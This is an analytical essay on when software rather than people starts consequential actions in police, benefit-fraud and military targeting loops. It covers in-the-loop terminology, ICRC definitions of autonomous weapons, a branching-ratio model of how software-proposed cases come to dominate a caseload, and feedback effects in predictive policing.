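# When AI Rather Than a Human Makes the First Move in Investigations and War

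## Investigative and military loops, and who starts them

Police investigations, intelligence work, benefit fraud checks and military targeting all run in loops, repeated cycles in which information prompts an action and the results of that action prompt the next one. For example, a detective follows up a tip, searches a flat and finds a phone containing the names of two more people to question. For most of the history of such work, people took every step, including deciding when to act and against whom. Software now takes some of those steps. Some programs rank benefit claimants by how likely they look to be cheating, and others pick out possible targets on a radar screen or in drone footage, often leaving a person to approve or reject the result. This section is about what it would mean for algorithms rather than people to start the important actions in these loops, and how anyone could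 tell that this had happened.

### The investigative loop

The College of Policing's *Investigation process* (2013), the official guidance for police in England and Wales, divides an investigation into phases, starting with "instigation". Somebody reports a crime or an incident online, by telephone, at a station counter or to an officer on patrol. Whoever takes the report gathers the first details, assesses the risk, checks existing intelligence and chooses a next step, such as sending an officer, referring the matter for investigation or taking no further action. Investigators then draw up a plan, gather material, examine it and test their hypotheses against it. If the evidence is good enough, the case moves towards a charge.

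A simplified version of the cycle has six steps. A lead comes in. The police establish a factual basis for suspicion (American lawyers call it the predicate), which the law generally requires before they may search or arrest anyone. They collect data, analyse it, and act on it by questioning, searching, arresting or charging someone. The action then produces new leads.

That last step closes the loop. The guidance tells investigators to keep re-evaluating their material and to look each time for further lines of enquiry. If four out of five witnesses remember a red car and the fifth does not, the investigator should look into the disagreement rather than simply side with the majority. The "golden hour", the period just after a report when evidence is easiest to secure, starts again when a new scene is found or a suspect is arrested. So a report from outside may start only the first turn of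 the loop, and later turns can start from whatever earlier ones produced.

### The targeting loop

Military targeting has much the same form. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* sets out six steps for dealing with targets that turn up too late for the day's plan: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain.

1. *Find.* Sensors, working to a collection plan that reflects the commander's priorities, detect something that might be a target.
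2. *Fix.* Further sensors confirm what it is and where it is, precisely enough to permit an attack.
3. *Track.* The sensors follow it. If they lose it, the staff may have to fix it again, or even find it again.
4. *Target.* Staff choose the effect they want and the weapon to produce it, estimate the collateral damage, check the rules of engagement, the law of war and the no-strike list, and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.
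5. *Engage.* The order goes to the weapon's operator, who carries out the attack.
6. *Assess.* Sensors return to look at the result, and staff may recommend a second attack.

A failed strike therefore leads back to another strike, and a successful one can also lead to new targets. The doctrine describes running the process partly "in reverse", with analysts using recorded sensor data to trace a target back to its origin, such as a base camp, where there may be something more valuable to attack. This proved especially useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. The US Army's targeting manual, *ATP 3-60*, also covers a cycle with differently named steps: find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze and disseminate. "Finish" is the raid or the strike. Soldiers then exploit and analyse what they capture, such as documents and phones, to find the next target, and at that point the targeting loop is hard to tell from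 an investigation.

In practice, loops can overlap and their steps can merge. For planned attacks, the Air Force usually has five daily tasking orders in progress at once, with one being assessed, one being executed and three being prepared, so the results of one cycle arrive after later cycles have begun. When an armed aircraft detects a target with its own sensors, finding and fixing may happen almost together, and the attack may follow without a lengthy approval process.

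### The common shape

The best-known description of this kind of cycle comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who in the 1970s divided it into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. Observing means taking in information, and orienting means making sense of it using what one already knows. After deciding and acting, one observes the results, and the cycle repeats. Boyd cared most about speed, because a side that completes the cycle faster than its opponent can act again before the opponent has understood the last move. The kill chain fits this scheme fairly well. Finding, fixing and tracking are observation and orientation, the target step is the decision, engagement is the act, and assessment is the next observation. In an investigation, the lead and the collected data are the observations, and analysis is the orientation.

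In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into only three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. They also distinguish the entity that sets the goals from the system it deploys to achieve them, though the two may overlap. This distinction is useful here because a person may set a loop's goal ("reduce fraud", "defend the ship") without helping to choose the particular claimant or aircraft that the loop acts on.

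### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human role in such systems are older than Boyd's scheme. According to *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA already divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report applied a three-part version to weapons. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, *on the loop* if it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and *out of the loop* if it acts with no human input. The same terms apply to civilian software. A program that cannot stop a benefit payment until an official agrees has a human in the loop, and one that stops payments while an official watches and can reverse its decisions has a human on the loop.

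Whether a human is "in the loop" depends on which loop is meant. The usual example is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and fires. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) places the human outside the loop if it covers only the missile's choice of course, but inside if it includes the pilot's decision to release the weapon. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, makes the same point with the same missile, then lists "over", "beside" and "after" the loop as further options. As the card in effect concedes, these terms also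 depend on how widely one draws the loop.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses ordinary cars to show that whether a human is in the loop depends on how the loop is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but on the loop if it is only managing speed and distance. Experts disagree about weapons in the same way. DiNapoli cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a human out of the loop if they only give the initial order. James Baker, however, argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop in some manner, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. If Baker is right, the phrase applies to every machine, so no one could break a promise to keep a human in the loop.

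Confusion of this kind has affected policy. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, complains that officials often cite a requirement for a human in the loop that the directive does not contain. The directive calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people confuse the tactical loop, which is the particular engagement, with the operational loop, in which a commander approves a mission and sends forces into the field. He says the operational loop always includes a human, while the tactical loop may not. His example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when threats arrive too fast for a person to handle. Horowitz finds human judgment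 in both the command that authorises the gun's use and the operator's decision to switch modes. That seems fair, though neither act selects a particular missile to shoot down.

The border between "on" and "out of" the loop is also not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, considers a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a set area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop because it both selects and engages its targets, although the commander's ability to turn it off might suggest a human on the loop. It allows that the difference is generally one of degree. Human Rights Watch had earlier treated weapons with a nominal overseer as effectively out of the loop where the supervision was very limited.

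### What the labels leave out

Even if everyone agreed on how to draw the loop, the labels would show whether a person can approve an action beforehand or stop it once it has begun, but not who started it.

Under a narrow definition of the loop, whether a weapon counts as "in the loop" does not depend on whether a human or a machine made the first move. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains that a Patriot air-defence battery can select a target autonomously but will not fire until a human presses a "Confirm" button. The Patriot therefore counts as "in the loop", even though the first step towards firing came from the software. With an air-to-air missile, the pilot picks out the hostile aircraft and the machine does the rest, so the missile counts as "out of the loop" even though a person began the attack.

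Activating a system is a different act from initiating an attack on a particular object, so people did not start the Patriot's attack merely by writing its targeting criteria and switching it on. The human's consent may also mean very little. DiNapoli observes that the concept of the loop sets no minimum standard for the human's part, so a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on counts as being in the loop just as much as one who understands the situation. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong.

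### Consequential actions and first movers

This section concerns *consequential* actions, meaning steps that change a person's legal position, liberty, property or safety, or that use force. Arrests, frozen bank accounts, formal demands for documents and missile launches all qualify. A program re-sorting a queue overnight does not, and neither does a flag in a database if nothing follows from it. Covert surveillance is a harder case, because the person watched may notice no change, and whether it alters their legal position depends on local law. This working definition is meant to cover both law enforcement and war, and does not come from a statute or treaty.

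The *first mover* is whoever or whatever starts a given action in a loop. The term is unrelated to the economist's "first-mover advantage", the benefit a firm may gain by entering a market before its rivals. Calling a program the first mover in an arrest means only that the arrest began with the program. The term applies to single actions, not whole loops, so the same loop may have a human first mover in the morning and a machine first mover in the afternoon.

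A hypothetical fraud unit in a benefits agency illustrates these distinctions. Its staff open 100 cases a week, based on telephone tips, referrals from other offices and oddities they notice in the files. Opening a case is a consequential action because it means sending the claimant a letter demanding bank statements by a certain date, on pain of losing the benefit. The unit also has software that searches the agency's records, including the results of earlier cases, and proposes more claimants to investigate. The software is a decision support system, meaning that it makes recommendations but a person makes the formal decision. An officer approves or rejects each proposal, and the results of the approved cases go back into the records.

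Suppose one officer opens two cases in a morning, the first because the claimant's neighbour rang the unit, and the second because software displayed the claimant's name and the officer clicked "approve". The letters sent in the two cases are identical and carry the same signature. Both cases had a human in the loop, but the software started the second.

### The missing threshold

It would be silly to say that the software had taken over the unit's first moves if it proposed one case a week, but odd to deny it if it proposed ten thousand and the officers approved nearly all of them. There is no agreed definition of where between the two the description starts to apply, or of what exactly to count.

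Related debates have not produced an agreed account of human control. In 2019 the states party to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, remark that the consensus stops there, and that even those who favour requiring "meaningful human control" have not settled what it demands. DiNapoli and Horowitz both want to abandon the language of the loop but disagree on its replacement. DiNapoli proposes meaningful human control as the standard for targeting. Horowitz prefers "human judgment", and reports that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing weapons do not meet. A UN arms conference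 in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, owing to American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Chin and colleagues find a similar gap in the literature on "loss of control" to AI, where writers often do not explain what control is.

These disputes are mostly about control and responsibility, and one could settle them all without learning who starts what. It would still be unclear what must be true of the fraud unit, or of an air-defence battery, before one could correctly say that its software now starts its consequential actions. It would also be unclear how anyone would recognise this change, since the fraud unit's letters would look the same as before, an officer would still sign each one, and the agency could still accurately describe its system as having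 a human in the loop.

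## What counts as making the first move

The fraud unit's two letters, one prompted by a neighbour's call and the other by a name on a screen, differ only in how the cases began. Describing that difference exactly requires separating five events that people often treat as one when they talk about "starting" something.

*Activation* means switching a system on and setting its limits, before anyone knows of a particular target or suspect. *Selection* means picking out one person or object. *Initiation* means starting a particular action against that person or object. *Approval* means that a human accepts what a machine proposes. *Execution* means carrying out the action, for example by sending a letter or firing a missile.

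Selection and initiation often happen together, but not always. A program that scores every claimant overnight selects whoever scores highest, but it initiates nothing if nobody looks at the scores. It initiates an action when it presents that claimant to an officer as a case to open. Execution is also easy to confuse with initiation because "start" can describe both. Pressing "send" on a letter to the claimant starts its delivery, but the case has already begun by then.

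### Four definitions

There are at least four plausible definitions of the first mover, and they do not always pick out the same party.

Under the *timing* definition, whoever or whatever acted earliest made the first move. This is the natural reading, but it needs a limit, because earlier actions lead up to every move. Someone wrote the fraud unit's software, someone else hired the officer, and a legislature created the benefit. The definition is useful only if it excludes everything before the first step against this claimant.

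Under the *difference* definition, the first mover is the party whose contribution was necessary for the action. Several parties usually qualify, since the letter required both the software's proposal and the officer's click. Sometimes nobody does. If the neighbour was going to ring the next day anyway, the letter would have gone out even without the software, although the software plainly started the case. It is more useful to ask the narrower question of why this claimant got a letter rather than the next one in the files. If the officer approves nearly everything, the officer's approval explains why letters go out at all, but the software's selection explains why they go to these people.

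Under the *reasons* definition, the first move belongs to whoever supplies the reasons that justify the action. Suppose the claimant asks why she must hand over her bank statements. If the officer can point to an undeclared account he found in her file, the reasons are his, no matter who first brought up her name. If he can say only that the program flagged her, any justification has to come from the program's calculation.

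Finally, under the *agenda* definition, the first move belongs to whoever chose the question or drew up the list from which the target came. A manager who shortlists three candidates has a good deal of power over an appointment even if others make the final choice. But the question and the list may come from different sources. In the fraud unit, the agency asks who is likely to be cheating, and the software produces the names.

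### Five test cases

The definitions agree in ordinary cases. If a detective sees a man climbing out of a shop window and arrests him, the detective acted first, made the difference, had the reasons and chose whom to watch. The following cases are harder.

A soldier buries a landmine, and months later a stranger steps on it. A smoke alarm in an empty flat signals the fire station, and firefighters break down the door. A sniffer dog sits down beside one passenger in a queue, and an officer searches her bag. An anonymous caller gives the police a name, and they question the man. Software proposes a suspect to an officer, who agrees to investigate.

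| Case | Timing | Difference | Reasons | Agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The mine | The soldier and the mine | The commander who wanted the field mined | The commander, who chose the field, and the designer, who set the trigger |
| Smoke alarm | The alarm | The alarm and the firefighters | Whoever decided that an alarm justifies breaking in | Whoever installed the alarm |
| Sniffer dog | The dog | The dog and the officer | The officer, relying on the dog | The handler, who chose the queue |
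| Anonymous tip | The caller | The caller and the police | The police if they checked the tip, otherwise the caller | The caller |
| Proposed suspect | The software | The software and the officer | The officer if she examined the evidence, otherwise only the software's output | The agency for the question, the software for the list |

Under the timing definition, the landmine is a first mover, even though it is only an explosive with a spring. The stranger stepped on it before it exploded, but was not acting against anyone. If this is right, a machine can make the first move without thinking or intending anything, and calling software a first mover does not imply that it has a mind.

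Machines such as smoke alarms have long started consequential actions, often to everyone's satisfaction. Few people would rather wait for a passer-by to notice the smoke, and firefighters can see once they are inside whether there is a fire.

If the handler leads the sniffer dog straight to one man because he looks nervous, the handler has made the first move, and the dog only confirms a suspicion. Likewise, a detective who types a suspect's name into a database and gets back a high risk score has made the first move. But if the software flags a name before the detective searches for anyone, the software has made the first move.

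Police have always relied on other people to start most of their cases, and nobody thinks they surrender their judgment by taking an anonymous tip. So the question cannot be whether the agency's own staff moved first. But an anonymous caller is a person who singled out another person. When the name comes from software, it is possible that nobody, inside the agency or outside it, has singled out the suspect.

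The timing definition works best for identifying who starts an action, with some help from the difference definition. A workable combination is that the first mover is *whoever or whatever takes the earliest step that singles out a particular person, object or state and leads to action against it*. If software flags a claimant but nobody reads the flag, and a neighbour's call a week later prompts an investigation, the neighbour is the first mover because the flag led to no action.

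The other two definitions are useful for different questions. Looking at whose reasons justify the action helps establish whether the human who approved it really decided anything. An officer may examine a proposal carefully and reach a sound decision of her own, even though the software started the case. Looking at who set the agenda helps establish who has power over the whole process, and someone could reasonably think this matters more than who moves first in any one case.

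### What engineers mean by initiative

Engineers have studied the division of work between people and machines for decades, mostly with vehicles and robots in mind. The best-known scale of automation comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the short version that most later writers use, it has ten levels:

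1. The computer offers no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto the action, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, and then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it "decides" to.
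10. It decides everything and ignores the human.

The scale was never about who makes the first move, so the machine does not become the first mover at any level. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) went back to the original three-page table, which divides the work into separate functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Only the human can request options, and only the computer can "tell". Johnson and colleagues infer that the whole scale rests on an unstated assumption that the human starts the activity. The table's original title also restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". So even at level 10, the computer has complete freedom only over a step that somebody else called for.

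The scale therefore measures how much of a task the machine performs once the task has begun. An officer who approves a suspect named by a program is at level 5 whether the officer asked for a name or the program offered one unprompted. The table's "start" function doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it comes after selection and approval and so means execution.

Johnson and colleagues also make a point that supports the agenda definition. Suppose one party gets the options and can filter them, and another chooses among them but has no other way of finding out what they are. It is not obvious which has more power, even though getting the options looks like the humbler job.

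Research on "mixed-initiative" systems, in which either the human or the machine may take the lead, comes closer to the question of who starts. The term dates back to a 1970 teaching program that held a dialogue with its students. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) argue that the standard definitions never make clear what "initiative" is. They quote a dictionary definition, the power or opportunity "to act or take charge before others do", which is close to the idea of a first mover. They divide a mission into three phases (setting the goal, planning and execution) and call the initiative in a phase mixed only if the human and the robot each have the authority to seize control of it from the other. They measure the amount of mixing by the number of phases that both may control, from zero to three. They found that in many supposedly mixed systems, the human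 can take over from the robot but not vice versa.

Jiang and Arkin's division into phases is useful because it allows a person to hold the initiative over the goal while a machine holds it over the plan. But authority to seize control is too strict a test for first moves, because a machine can start an action without being able to take one over. The fraud unit's program cannot take control from the officer, yet it started one of the officer's two cases that morning. Their scheme is also consistent with the verdict on the landmine, since it includes "reactive" robots, which take the initiative when a sensor reading triggers them, without reasoning about whether they should.

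### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gave a more official answer to the question of who makes the first move in war in its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons. After a person activates or launches such a weapon, it "self-initiates or triggers a strike" in response to what its sensors detect. The user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will apply force. This definition separates activation, which a person does, from initiation, which the weapon does.

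The weapon strikes when the sensor data match a *target profile*, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. Richard Moyes explained the idea in a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons. A common type of anti-personnel mine is triggered when a weight of more than about 10 kilograms compresses a spring. For an anti-vehicle mine, the figure might be 150 kilograms. Other weapons use heat, sound or a radar signature. The profile stands in for what the user wants to hit, but it never matches perfectly. A farmer or a goat can also set off a mine meant for soldiers.

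Article 36 contrasts two ways of applying force. With a rifle or an ordinary bomb, a person decides to apply force at a certain place and time (a "where and when") because they believe the target is there. A mine or a missile-defence system applies force to a "what", meaning anything that fits its target profile within a certain area and period.

Whether a system makes the first move does not depend on how sophisticated it is. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) notes that a weapon could be very simple in design and still highly autonomous in its targeting. It contrasts autonomous weapons with those whose user chooses the specific target, time and place at launch, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive.

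The ICRC's definition doesn't cover every machine that makes the first move, because it includes only those that both select a target and apply force to it. The same ICRC report cites a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the definition, while 50 used automatic target recognition only to help a human operator decide whether to attack. A Patriot battery that fires only after someone presses "Confirm" falls outside the definition, even though its software began the attack. Meeting the definition is therefore good evidence that a machine makes the first move in a strike, but a machine may also make the first move in strikes by systems that don't meet it.

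The ICRC has since dropped "self-initiates" from its definitions and says instead that the weapon, or information from the environment, "triggers" a strike. Elsewhere it describes the person or object struck as the trigger. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, combined these ideas when he said that such weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user". These descriptions differ on whether the weapon, its surroundings or the victim triggers the strike, but none of them has the user triggering it.

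### "Always made by a human"

A serious objection to all this comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, which the ICRC published in October 2025, criticizes supporters of these weapons for describing the machines as making a "decision". According to the paper, the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack "is always made by a human". The 2026 revised edition keeps the sentence. If it is true without qualification, no weapon has ever made, or will ever make, the first move in an attack.

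To support this, the ICRC argues that each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a target, that is a separate attack, which began when a human activated the weapon. It acknowledges that views differ. One of its reasons is that the law requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful, and with these weapons they can do so only before activation. Another is that a treaty on mines already applies several of the rules for attacks from the moment someone lays the mine.

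The ICRC's view that an attack begins when the weapon is switched on makes good sense as law. It prevents a commander from switching on a weapon and then disowning what it does, and it obliges the commander to consider every strike that might follow. But it gives odd results as a description of events. Suppose an operator switches on an air-defence battery at eight in the morning and it fires at six aircraft during the afternoon. On the ICRC's view, the operator started six attacks at eight o'clock. The number of attacks started in the morning would therefore depend on how many aircraft the battery fired at later.

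Shortly after the sentence about human decisions, the paper adds that users "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike. Both statements can be true if the human decision is to attack whatever fits the profile. In that case, the objection does not show that a human initiates each strike. The objection also does not extend to software that only proposes targets or suspects, because the paper sets decision support systems aside.

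### The regress argument

Behind the objection there is a more general argument, which applies to fraud software as much as to weapons. James Baker's claim that a human is always in the loop relies on something like it. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A machine acts only if something has set it going.
2. Whatever set it going was either a human or another machine.
3. If it was another machine, something must have set that machine going too, and the series of machines cannot go back for ever.
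4. So every series of machine actions begins with a human act.
5. Whoever begins a series makes the first move in every action within it.
6. Therefore a human makes the first move in every action that a machine takes.

Premises 1 to 3 are safe enough, and step 4 follows from them. Today one program may launch another, which launches a third, but a person started the chain by pressing a button or signing a contract. Premise 5 is the problem because it shifts from who makes the first move in a *series* to who makes the first move in a *particular action*.

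Premise 5 is also too broad, because it implies that hardly anyone below the top of an organisation ever starts anything. For example, a general orders soldiers to arrest anyone out after curfew, and one night a private sees a woman in the street and arrests her. By premise 5, the general rather than the private made the first move in her arrest, and in every other arrest under the order. If a government told the general to impose the curfew, then the general did not make the first move either.

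A defender might answer that the private has a will of his own and the landmine has none, so the private starts a new series of events while the mine only continues the one its layer started. This is the best defence available, and it may well be right about responsibility, since we blame people for what they do with tools and a mine cannot share the blame. But the mine's lack of a will does not make the mine-layer any better informed, because neither the mine-layer nor the general had a particular person in mind.

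The reply to the regress argument is therefore that a person who activates a system decides what kind of thing will trigger it, but not which particular one. A soldier who lays a mine decides that anything heavy enough on that path will set it off, without deciding that a particular farmer will do so on a particular day. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* similarly argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control while the weapon is in use.

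### How far the reply goes

The reply defeats premise 5, but its strength depends on how wide the category is. Suppose a benefits agency has a million claimants, tells its software to consider only the 50,000 who moved house recently, and gets back one name. People narrowed the field by a factor of 20, and the software narrowed it by a factor of 50,000. The software therefore did far more to single out that claimant, but these factors do not measure importance, and the choice to look at people who had moved may be the most questionable part of the exercise.

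At the other extreme, the category may have only one member. When a ship's operator sees a single missile approaching and switches the Phalanx gun to automatic, he has technically chosen only a category, but he has in effect started the attack on that missile. He has not done so for each target the gun fires at if he leaves it in automatic mode for a week. The ICRC appears to accept that this is a matter of degree, since it recommends limits on the duration, area and scale of such weapons' use, partly so that humans can exercise judgment over "a specific attack".

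The user may also decide some details of a case and leave others to the system. Suppose the police load a photograph of a wanted man into a camera system, and a week later it alerts them that he is at a railway station. A human made the first move against him, because the police chose whom to look for and the system supplied only the time and place. But if the system has mistaken a stranger for the wanted man, the machine made the first move against the stranger, because no human chose to look for that person.

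The reply also does not undermine the ICRC's legal position, because commanders can be fully answerable for strikes they did not initiate, just as the owner of a dangerous dog can be answerable for a bite. Whether a gap in responsibility still arises when a machine makes the first move is a separate dispute.

Finally, the reply grants that humans settle the category, but they may not always do so. Article 36 considers systems that might construct their own target profiles, and wants the law to prohibit weapons that can change the conditions under which they apply force. The ICRC has a similar worry about machine-learning weapons whose functioning can change after an attack has begun. A person would still have switched such a weapon on, so the first four steps of the regress argument would still hold, but that person would have chosen neither the target nor the kind of target.

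## How repetition shifts the first move to the machine

The regress argument fails because a person can begin a series of actions without beginning each action in it. This distinction hardly matters for a single decision, but in a loop it matters more with each repetition. Suppose a neighbour rings the fraud unit about a claimant, and an officer finds and records that the claimant shares a bank account with a cousin. The software uses that record to propose investigating the cousin. The cousin's file leads it to propose a former landlord, and the landlord's file leads it to propose two more tenants. Officers approve all four proposals. The neighbour singled out the first claimant, but the software selected everyone investigated after that, using records that the earlier cases had created.

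One case has always led to another. When a detective finds names on a suspect's phone, the detective decides whom to visit, so a person makes the first move each time. When software proposes the next case instead, the share of first moves that people make depends on the *follow-on rate*, the average number of further cases that each case leads to through the software's proposals.

### A model of the fraud unit

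A simple model shows the effect. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real agency. Officers open H cases a week on human leads, such as tips and referrals. Each case leads, through the software, to r further cases on average, which officers open the following week. The original H cases therefore produce Hr cases, those produce Hr², and so on. If r is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the weekly total settles at

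H + Hr + Hr² + Hr³ + … = H/(1 − r).

People start H of these cases. The software starts the rest, and its share of the total is exactly r. With H = 100, the unit's week looks like this:

| Follow-on rate (r) | Cases people start | Cases software starts | Total | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 25 | 125 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |

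Above r = 0.5, the software starts more cases than people do, though this may not happen at once, and nobody has to decide that it should. At r = 0.8, the unit opens 100 cases in the first week, 180 in the second and 244 in the third. The software starts 144 of the third week's cases and officers start 100, although nobody has changed a setting since the first day. The weekly total passes 450 in the eleventh week.

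At r = 1, the loop can continue without people starting new cases. If tips and referrals stopped while r was 0.8, the unit would gradually run out of work, with 500 cases one week, 400 the next and 320 the week after. At r = 1, each case leads to another, so the caseload would stay the same. If the tips kept coming, it would grow by 100 every week. Above 1, it would grow even without tips. In all these cases, an officer would still approve each case and sign each letter.

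The arithmetic is well established. Statisticians use a model called a Hawkes process for events that trigger further events, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (2024) calls outside events "immigrants" and the events they trigger "offspring". The average number of offspring per event is the branching ratio, which corresponds to r, and the process has a stable, finite average rate only if this ratio is below 1. *Effective Measure of Endogeneity for the Autoregressive Conditional Duration Point Processes* (2013) gives the other result used here, that with a constant flow of immigrants, the branching ratio equals the share of all events that are offspring. Neither paper is about investigations or treats 0.5 as special, and the threshold is used here only because offspring are the majority of events above it.

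### Rejecting most proposals does not prevent it

Because r counts only the cases that officers open, it equals the number of proposals per case multiplied by the share that officers approve. If each case yields four proposals and officers reject three of them, r is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the loop can continue without officers starting any new cases themselves. The result is the same if each case yields ten proposals and officers reject nine. If the software makes only one proposal for every five cases, officers may still start most cases themselves, even if they approve every proposal.

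A high override rate, the share of proposals that reviewers reject or change, is therefore poor evidence on its own that people make most of the first moves. The officers control only the share of proposals they accept unchanged. If they halve that share, whoever configures the software can cancel the effect by doubling the number of proposals, provided the extra ones are as good as the rest.

### When there are too few staff

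A real unit can't grow from 100 cases a week to 500 just because its software has found more people to investigate. Suppose its staff can open only 200 a week. At r = 0.8, last week's 200 cases yield 160 proposals that officers would approve. With the 100 tips and referrals that also come in, there are 260 candidates for 200 places.

If the human leads have priority, officers open all 100 of them and 100 of the software's proposals, so people and the software each start half the cases. But if the software ranks all the candidates together and puts its own proposals at the top, officers open 160 of the software's proposals and only 40 of the human leads, so the software starts 80% of the cases. Only the order of the queue differs between the two versions. The staff, the software and the standard for approval are the same. If r were 1, the software's proposals would fill all 200 places, and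 officers would not open a case in response to the neighbour's calls, even if the neighbour rang every day.

When a tip ranks high enough to be considered, a human has still made the first move, because the neighbour singled out the claimant before the program did. But the program's ranking determines which neighbours' tips are considered. Counting first moves leaves out this power, which the agenda definition includes.

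### What the model leaves out

In the model, all the software's proposals come from earlier cases. But a program may also scan the whole caseload every night and propose people who have no connection with any previous case. If such a scan added 100 cases a week to the 100 that people start, then even at r = 0.2 there would be 250 cases in total, and people would start only 40% of them. So a follow-on rate below 0.5 doesn't guarantee that people start most cases.

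The model also treats r as constant. In practice, r would probably fall, because the number of claimants is limited, the software would use up its best candidates first, and officers would approve fewer of the rest. Even if r stayed at exactly 1, chance would eventually end every chain, since some cases lead to three more and others to none, though this would probably take years for a unit with a hundred cases in hand. The model also counts every case equally, whether it ends in a letter or in someone losing their home.

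Measuring r in a real agency is difficult unless its files record what prompted each case. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) explains that a burst of events may come from more outside starts or from a higher branching ratio, and that the total alone is not enough to distinguish them. Analysts who overlook a change in the outside flow will overestimate the ratio, sometimes so much that a stable process seems to be at the point of sustaining itself. For example, a television programme about benefit fraud might bring in a wave of tips that looks, in the weekly totals, like software generating new cases from its earlier ones. The timing of events can help, because cases triggered by earlier cases follow them in a regular pattern, while cases started from outside arrive regardless of what came before, but it would be much easier to record the origin of each case when it opens.

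Most importantly, the model leaves out the possibility that the software learns from the cases it starts. The model gives the number of those cases, but it cannot show whether the software is looking in the right places, or whether anyone could ever tell from the results if it wasn't.

### Feedback in predictive policing

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will occur. These programs usually flag places rather than people, so an officer who stops someone on a flagged street makes the first move against that person. The studies therefore do not show machines starting cases against individuals, but they do show what happens when a system's output determines which data it receives next.

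The best-known study, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve* (2016), compared police drug records in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two largely non-white and poor areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on the records for each day of 2011. This algorithm is a Hawkes process, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate nearby. The algorithm would have targeted black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same for both groups.

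To test for feedback, they assumed that police sent to a flagged area would find 20% more crime there, and added those crimes to the data for later predictions. The gap in predicted crime rates between flagged areas and the rest grew wider than in a run without the added crimes, because the algorithm in effect treated the crimes found through extra policing as a rise in crime.

Critics pointed out that PredPol did not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum and her colleagues replied that they chose drugs because health surveys offered an independent check, and that any reasonable model would behave similarly if fed uncorrected police records. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, also noted that the study did not use any predictions PredPol had issued. The reply to the critics is convincing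 about the mechanism, but it does not establish the size of the effect, because the 20% was an assumption and had not been measured in Oakland.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the mechanism mathematically. Its model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of red and black balls, with a colour for each area. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour. The urn represents the police database, and its mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

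Suppose a visit to area A has a 10% chance of turning up a crime and a visit to area B an 11% chance. If the urn starts evenly mixed, about 52% of the new balls will be B's. Once B has 52% of the balls, it also gets 52% of the visits, which raises its share of new balls to about 55%. Ensign and colleagues proved that as this repeats, the officer eventually goes only to B, although an allocation in proportion to crime would send the officer there about 52% of the time. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the final split depends on the starting mix and on luck, so it may still be uneven.

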